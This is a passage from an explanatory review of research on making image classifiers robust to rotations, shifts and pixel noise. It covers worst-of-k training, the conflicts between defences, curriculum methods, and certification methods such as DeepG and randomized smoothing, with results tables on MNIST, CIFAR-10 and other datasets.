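The penalty removed about a fifth of the failures that worst-of-10 training left. It helped random augmentation even more, raising accuracy by 15 points, which put that method slightly ahead of plain worst-of-10 with a fraction of the computation. The conference version by Yang and colleagues gives slightly different figures, 71.0% for worst-of-10 and 76.6% with the penalty. They chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the penalised networks' results, but those networks stayed ahead over a wide range of λ.

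The choice of D matters less. Squared distance between the outputs gave 77.1%, close to the 77.5% for Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* compared several such penalties, and its synthetic experiments favoured squared distance.

### When does robustness cost natural accuracy?

For pixel noise, other researchers had constructed examples in which the most robust classifier must be less accurate on unmodified pictures, even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues proved that rotations and shifts need not have this cost. They divide the pictures into separate sets, each holding the versions of one picture that differ by a small rotation or shift. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

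- Within a set, the version carries no information about the label. Once the set is known, the tilt adds nothing.
- The available classifiers include every function that gives a single constant output on each set.

Under these assumptions, any classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss also has the lowest possible natural loss. All versions in a set have the same label probabilities, so one output is best for all of them. A classifier that always gives this output has the lowest natural loss, and its worst-case loss equals its natural loss because its output never varies within a set. Worst-case loss can never be below natural loss, so no other classifier can do better on either measure.

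The theorem depends on the sets being separate. Rotating a 6 by 30° six times makes it a 9, so if every 30° rotation had to preserve the output, the two digits would need the same label. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the pictures people actually see fall into separate groups, with near-upright sixes in one and near-upright nines in another. Pixel noise generally doesn't allow such a division, because one picture can lie within ε of pictures from two classes.

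The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier under the true distribution of pictures, not a network trained on a limited sample. The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, agree with it. The digits in SVHN already appear at various tilts. Natural accuracy rose from 95.5% with standard training to 96.0% with worst-of-10 and 96.1% with the penalty, while grid accuracy rose from 18.9% to 90.4% and 92.7%. Plain random augmentation, however, lowered natural accuracy to 94.0%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered natural accuracy by about 1.4 points compared with worst-of-10 alone. Also on CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training on both the original and the worst copy gave 93.4% natural accuracy, higher than standard training, but only 68.1% grid accuracy.

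### Does a better search make better training?

Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve training further. Yang and colleagues' results with more copies give this little support. With one version of the penalised training, they measured grid accuracy of 73.4% for k = 1, 77.3% for k = 10 and 77.5% for k = 20. With another penalty, raising k from 10 to 20 increased it by 0.9 points. Training took about three times as long with k = 20 as with k = 10.

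Gradient search was a weak attack, as expected, but training with it worked surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues ran five gradient steps from a random starting point for each picture, which takes about as much computation as worst-of-10. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 89.9% accuracy under gradient search and 69.7% under grid search, but its grid accuracy was only 1.5 points below that of worst-of-10 training. Combined with a penalty, gradient search produced the 78.9% in the table. With the same penalty, it also raised grid accuracy from 49.3% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It made little difference on SVHN.

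Repetition probably explains much of the contrast. Yang and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, so each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures came up about 100 times. An attack that starts from one point has a single chance to find a failure, but training repeats the attack about 100 times per picture, each time from a new starting point and against a slightly different network. Over the same number of steps, worst-of-10 tries about 1,000 transformations of each picture, which may be why doubling k adds so little.

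This also weakens an argument in the 2019 MIT paper. Kanbak and colleagues had trained networks on the output of their gradient method, ManiFool, with less success than worst-of-10. Engstrom and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the difficulty of following gradients on this loss surface. That difficulty does hinder attackers, but it did not prevent effective training.

### Building robustness into the network

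A designer can also build some insensitivity to rotation into a network's structure. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, a rotation-equivariant network that applies each filter in four orientations 90° apart and in mirror image. This guarantees that the network's internal features rearrange predictably when the picture turns by 90°, but not when it turns by 12°. With standard training, the network reached only 16.9% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random augmentation raised this to 71.6%, well above the 58.3% of an ordinary network with the same augmentation, but slightly below an ordinary network that also had the penalty. On SVHN, the penalised network led by more, with 90.7% against 84.9%. Yang and colleagues left combining the two approaches to future work.

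They also tried a two-stage system, in which one network estimates the rotation and shift and a second classifies the corrected picture. Its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.9% when it had to turn the attacked picture back, which lost more of the edges in a second transformation. Accuracy was 83.1%, which would beat everything else, when they instead subtracted the estimate from the attacker's true angle and shifts and transformed the original picture by the remainder. A real defender has neither the original picture nor those numbers.

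For shifts alone, a network's architecture can help far more, as Michaeli and Soudry showed with their alias-free transformer. They compared it with a design that uses the signal itself to choose which values to keep, so that the choice moves with the image. That design took 98 hours to train, while the alias-free transformer took 487. Both kept 81.3% accuracy under the worst whole-pixel cyclic shift. When the grid included half-pixel shifts, accuracy fell to 78.2% for the signal-based design and 81.1% for the alias-free transformer.

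Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, made a simpler change to VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Its final layers have a separate weight for each position in the picture, so their output depends on where an object lies. The researchers added layers that average each feature over all positions. On 160 ImageNet classes, this cut the mean loss of accuracy under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05. They conclude that such changes are better than data augmentation alone, but their classification results compare the modified networks only with the original design. The ResNets that Engstrom and colleagues attacked already average over positions before the final layer, and the attacks still worked. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues expected no benefit for rotation, and accuracy fell steadily in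 all their networks as the angle rose to 20°.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalises a network when the regions that support its decision do not move with the picture. The method searches the original picture for a small group of regions that is enough to produce the label, then trains the network to rely on the matching regions after a flip or rotation. Averaged over cropping, rotation, scaling and affine warping (which can also slant the picture), accuracy rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for the newer ConvNeXt-B. Under rotation alone, the ResNet-50 gained 0.7 points and ConvNeXt-B lost 0.2.

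These gains are much smaller than the 15 points that Yang and colleagues' penalty added to random augmentation, but they were measured differently. Jiao and colleagues reported average accuracy and did not search for the worst transformation of each picture. Average accuracy leaves less room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation already gave 91% on a random transformation when its grid accuracy was 59%. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also report averages, so we can't tell from either 2026 study whether its method would do better than worst-of-10 training against an attacker who searches.

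## What does worst-of-k training leave unprotected?

Worst-of-k training prepares a network only for small rotations and shifts. An attacker can add pixel noise instead, or find a rotation that neither the training nor the test included.

### Training on pixel noise

Training against pixel noise works much like worst-of-k training. For each picture, the program uses gradient search to find noise of at most ε that raises the loss, then trains on the noisy copy. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether networks trained this way also withstand rotations and shifts. The figures are percentages of test images.

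| Dataset | Training | Natural | Grid | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 26.0 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| MNIST | Pixel noise | 98.7 | 1.2 | 34.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel noise | 80.2 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 21.0 |

The noise-trained MNIST network failed on almost every digit. Under rotations alone, it was as accurate as the standard network, so its extra failures come from shifts, alone or combined with a rotation. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised grid accuracy by 3 points but lowered accuracy under shifts alone and under rotations alone.

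Engstrom and colleagues also let the attacker use both methods at full strength, adding noise to a rotated and shifted picture. The drops in accuracy roughly added up. If noise alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 points and rotation and translation alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested worst-of-10 networks against both grid search and pixel noise. The networks correctly classified 94.6% of MNIST digits and about 83% of CIFAR-10 pictures under grid search, but none under pixel noise. Standard networks also classified none correctly under pixel noise, so worst-of-10 training gave no measurable protection against it.

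### A task in which the two defences conflict

Tramèr and Boneh constructed an artificial task in which a classifier that resists one attack is vulnerable to the other. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and d weak features, each with mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1.

If α = 2 and d = 400, the strong feature averages 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each weak feature averages 0.1 or −0.1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 400 does 97.7% of the time, exactly as often as the strong feature.

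The noise attack can change every feature by 2α/√d, here 0.2. This moves the weak features' average from 0.1 to −0.1, so their sum now indicates the wrong label as reliably as it indicated the right one before. The strong feature's average falls only from 1 to 0.8, and its sign is still right about 95% of the time. A classifier that resists noise must therefore rely on the strong feature.

For the other attack, the features form a grid of pixels. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Moving the weak features makes no difference, because they are interchangeable. The classifier cannot easily find the strong feature, since a value near 1 does not stand out among 48 weak features with a standard deviation of 1. It can instead ignore all 49 positions and add up the remaining 352 features, which gives the right label 97% of the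 time. But noise defeats this classifier because it uses only weak features.

The proof extends the conflict to every possible classifier. Noise turns a picture labelled +1 into one with a positive strong feature and mostly negative evidence from the weak ones. A shift can give a picture labelled −1 almost the same appearance. Its weak features already lean negative, and the attacker chooses a shift that puts a suitably positive value where the strong feature normally sits. The classifier then receives nearly indistinguishable pictures with opposite labels. If N is the number of positions the strong feature can reach, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least

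1/2 − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) stands for a term no larger than some constant divided by √N. Always answering +1 gives an average error of exactly 1/2, so when N is large, no classifier can do much better than that. For N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated the minimum average error numerically at about 0.425. Against either attack alone, a suitable classifier can keep its error below 10%.

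### Training on both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on real pictures. For each picture, they generated a noisy copy and a worst-of-10 copy, and trained on the one with the higher loss. In the table, "both attacks" is the percentage of pictures that a network classifies correctly both under noise and at every rotation and shift in the search. This is the network's accuracy against an attacker who can choose either method for each picture.

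| Dataset | Training | Both attacks | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel noise | 0.2 | 45.8 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| MNIST | Joint | 83.8 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel noise | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 65.7 | 72.4 |

Joint training works far better than training on either attack alone. A network that matched each specialised network on its own attack could reach 91.4% in the "both attacks" column on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10, but the jointly trained networks fell short of these figures by 7.6 and 5.3 points. These results come from 1,000 test images per dataset, so each accuracy could be off by two or three points.

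Average error was about 12% on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10, much lower than the theoretical minimum of roughly 42% in the artificial task. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their task is far simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that such failures are inevitable in practice. They suggest that networks rely on superficial patterns with properties similar to those of the features in their task. But the task's weak features have no spatial arrangement, while a wheel in a photograph keeps its shape when the picture moves, so a classifier can recognise it in its new position.

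The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures under the attacks used in joint training. They could therefore resist both kinds of attack on pictures they had trained on, but this did not carry over to new ones. More training data might narrow that gap, but it could not help in the artificial task, where the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the true distribution.

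Tramèr and Boneh also noticed that rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures have black borders, so a program could send pictures with such borders to the worst-of-10 network and all others to the noise-trained network. This would give an average accuracy of about 77%, higher than any jointly trained network achieved. But an attacker could rotate a picture slightly and then add noise, which would send it to the network with no defence against noise.

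Jointly trained networks are vulnerable to such mixtures too. A blended attack limits rotation and translation to a share β of their allowed range, and noise to a share 1 − β of its own. With β = 0.5, this permits rotations up to 15°, shifts up to 1.5 pixels and noise up to half of ε. Tramèr and Boneh drew random transformations, searched for the worst noise on each and kept the most damaging result. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. The combined attack in the 2019 MIT study, by contrast, used both methods at full strength.

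Blending a shift with pixel noise can help an attacker against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. A small shift may already move the strong feature to a position where it has little weight. A larger shift would then add nothing, so the attacker can use most of the allowance for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that blending two kinds of pixel noise gives no such advantage against this kind of classifier. Against a CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

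### Other attempts to combine the defences

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations and shifts, not the worst ones. They proved a different conflict, for an artificial task in which the strong feature stays at the centre of the picture and rotation rearranges the weak ones. The strong feature has the right sign with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy under random rotation is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under noise is at most

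1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p

With p = 0.7 and 95% accuracy under rotation, accuracy under noise cannot exceed 59%. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high depends on p. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p under both attacks, because rotation leaves that feature in place and small noise cannot change its sign. If p is 0.95, both accuracies can be 95%.

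Their experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. As they widened the range of rotations in training, the networks' labels became more stable under random rotation and less stable under noise. Training with stronger noise had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in rotation-equivariant networks. These tests used rotations of up to 180°, far beyond the usual 30°, and measured average behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how much worst-of-k training would reduce robustness to noise.

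Kamath and colleagues also proposed a curriculum, which starts with easier examples and makes them harder in steps. Each time the training program shrinks its parameter updates, it widens the range of rotations and raises ε. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255 of the full brightness range and random rotations of up to 180°.

| Training | Natural | Pixel noise | Random rotation |
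|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Rotation only | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Noise, then rotation | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Rotation, then noise | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Both at full strength | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Both, in steps | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Rotation, then both in steps | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training on one attack after the other fails because the second stage erases the robustness gained in the first. The curriculum does better than full-strength training on all three measures. Still, the natural accuracy of its best version is 13 points lower than that of noise training alone and 18 points lower than that of rotation training alone.

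Noise training conflicts with some kinds of spatial robustness but not all. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) compared rotations and shifts with the attack by Xiao and colleagues, which displaces each pixel separately. As they strengthened the noise training, networks became more robust to this attack but tended to become less robust to rotations and shifts. They attribute this to differences in which pixels most affect each network's output. In noise-trained networks these pixels are few and lie mostly along the outlines of objects, while in networks trained on rotations and shifts they are spread over much more of the picture.

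Sun and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary pictures and all three attacks together, recalculating the weight of each loss at every step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over several attack strengths was 51.7% under noise and 66.4% under rotations and shifts, compared with 49.7% and 65.0% when every loss had equal weight. The result for rotations and shifts is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues used gradient search. Even their ordinary network scored 57% on that measure, although grid search reduces a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to a few per cent. The ranges of rotations and shifts differ, but a gap that large suggests that gradient search missed many failures.

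### Between the grid points

Yang and colleagues checked how much the usual 775-point grid misses by testing 7,500 points, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. This reduced the spacing between neighbouring points from 1.5 pixels or 2° to about 0.7 pixels or 0.8°. Accuracy fell only slightly for the worst-of-10 networks they tested, and fell less with a penalty on changes in the output.

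The coarser grid therefore seems good enough for comparing training methods, but neither grid can prove that a particular picture is safe.

### Proving robustness over a range of angles

A proof has to cover every angle in a range, including those that no one has tried. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, build on DeepG, a method from 2019 that does this by putting limits on the value of every pixel as the picture turns. For rotation, it works as follows:

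1. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, for example of 1° each.
2. Within an interval, rotate the picture to several sample angles and record each pixel's value.
3. For each pixel, fit one straight line below the recorded values and another above them, as close as possible.
4. Calculate how far the pixel's value could cross either line between the samples, and move the lines outwards by at least that much.
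5. Carry the resulting limits through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the score of each class.
6. Certify the interval if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The picture counts as certified only if every interval passes.

Step 4 uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, to turn a line fitted to samples into a proven bound. Suppose the gap between a pixel's value and its lower line cannot change by more than 0.08 per degree. Measuring the gap at the middle of each quarter of a 1° interval puts every angle within 0.125° of a measurement, so the gap can be at most 0.08 × 0.125 = 0.01 smaller than the nearest measurement. If the smallest measured gap is 0.002, the pixel can fall at most 0.008 below the line, so lowering the line by 0.008 makes it valid for the whole interval.

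The limits also allow many pictures that no rotation could produce, because each pixel can vary independently within its own limits. The calculations inside the network loosen the limits further. A picture may therefore fail certification even though no rotation fools the network. The network's true robustness over the range can be higher than its certified accuracy and lower than its grid accuracy.

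DeepG is slow because it fits the lines with a general-purpose optimiser and repeatedly subdivides intervals to find the correction. Cohen and colleagues' Super-DeepG uses direct formulas and a fixed subdivision, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° in either direction, this cut the time per picture from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds, though some of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Both versions certified the same share of pictures.

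| Dataset | Rotation range | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 59 | 18 | 3.73 |

Certified accuracy drops sharply on harder datasets, even though the range of angles is smaller. Each row covers only the first 100 test images, so the CIFAR-10 figure could be off by about 9 points and the TinyImageNet figure by about 8. The networks are also small, with two to five convolutional layers, compared with about 50 layers in the ImageNet network of the 2019 study.

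Cohen and colleagues evaluated a second group of networks, which other researchers had trained specifically to make certification easier, on 10,000 test images. Over the same ranges of angles, certified accuracy was 94.3% on MNIST (natural accuracy 99.2%), 63.1% on CIFAR-10 (natural 80.5%) and 13.0% on TinyImageNet (natural 26.0%).

All these results are for rotation alone. Cohen and colleagues certified shifts separately, and 98 of 100 MNIST digits passed for shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction. They state that the same mathematics covers combined transformations but report no results for them. The number of cases grows quickly when the attacker can both rotate and shift the picture. Their MNIST tests used intervals of 1° for rotation and 0.2 pixels for shifts. At that spacing, rotations of up to 30° need 60 intervals. The full attack space also includes shifts of up to 3 pixels, which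 raises the count to 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 combinations per picture.

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and takes a vote, much like the voting defence that Engstrom and colleagues tried. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a statistical argument guarantees that no transformation within a certain range would change the result of an ideal vote over all possible copies. The method can only estimate that margin from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single picture. The method needs only the network's outputs, which makes it easier to use with large networks. Cohen and colleagues, who want to detect runways as an aircraft lands, chose not to use it because they need a guarantee that is certain.
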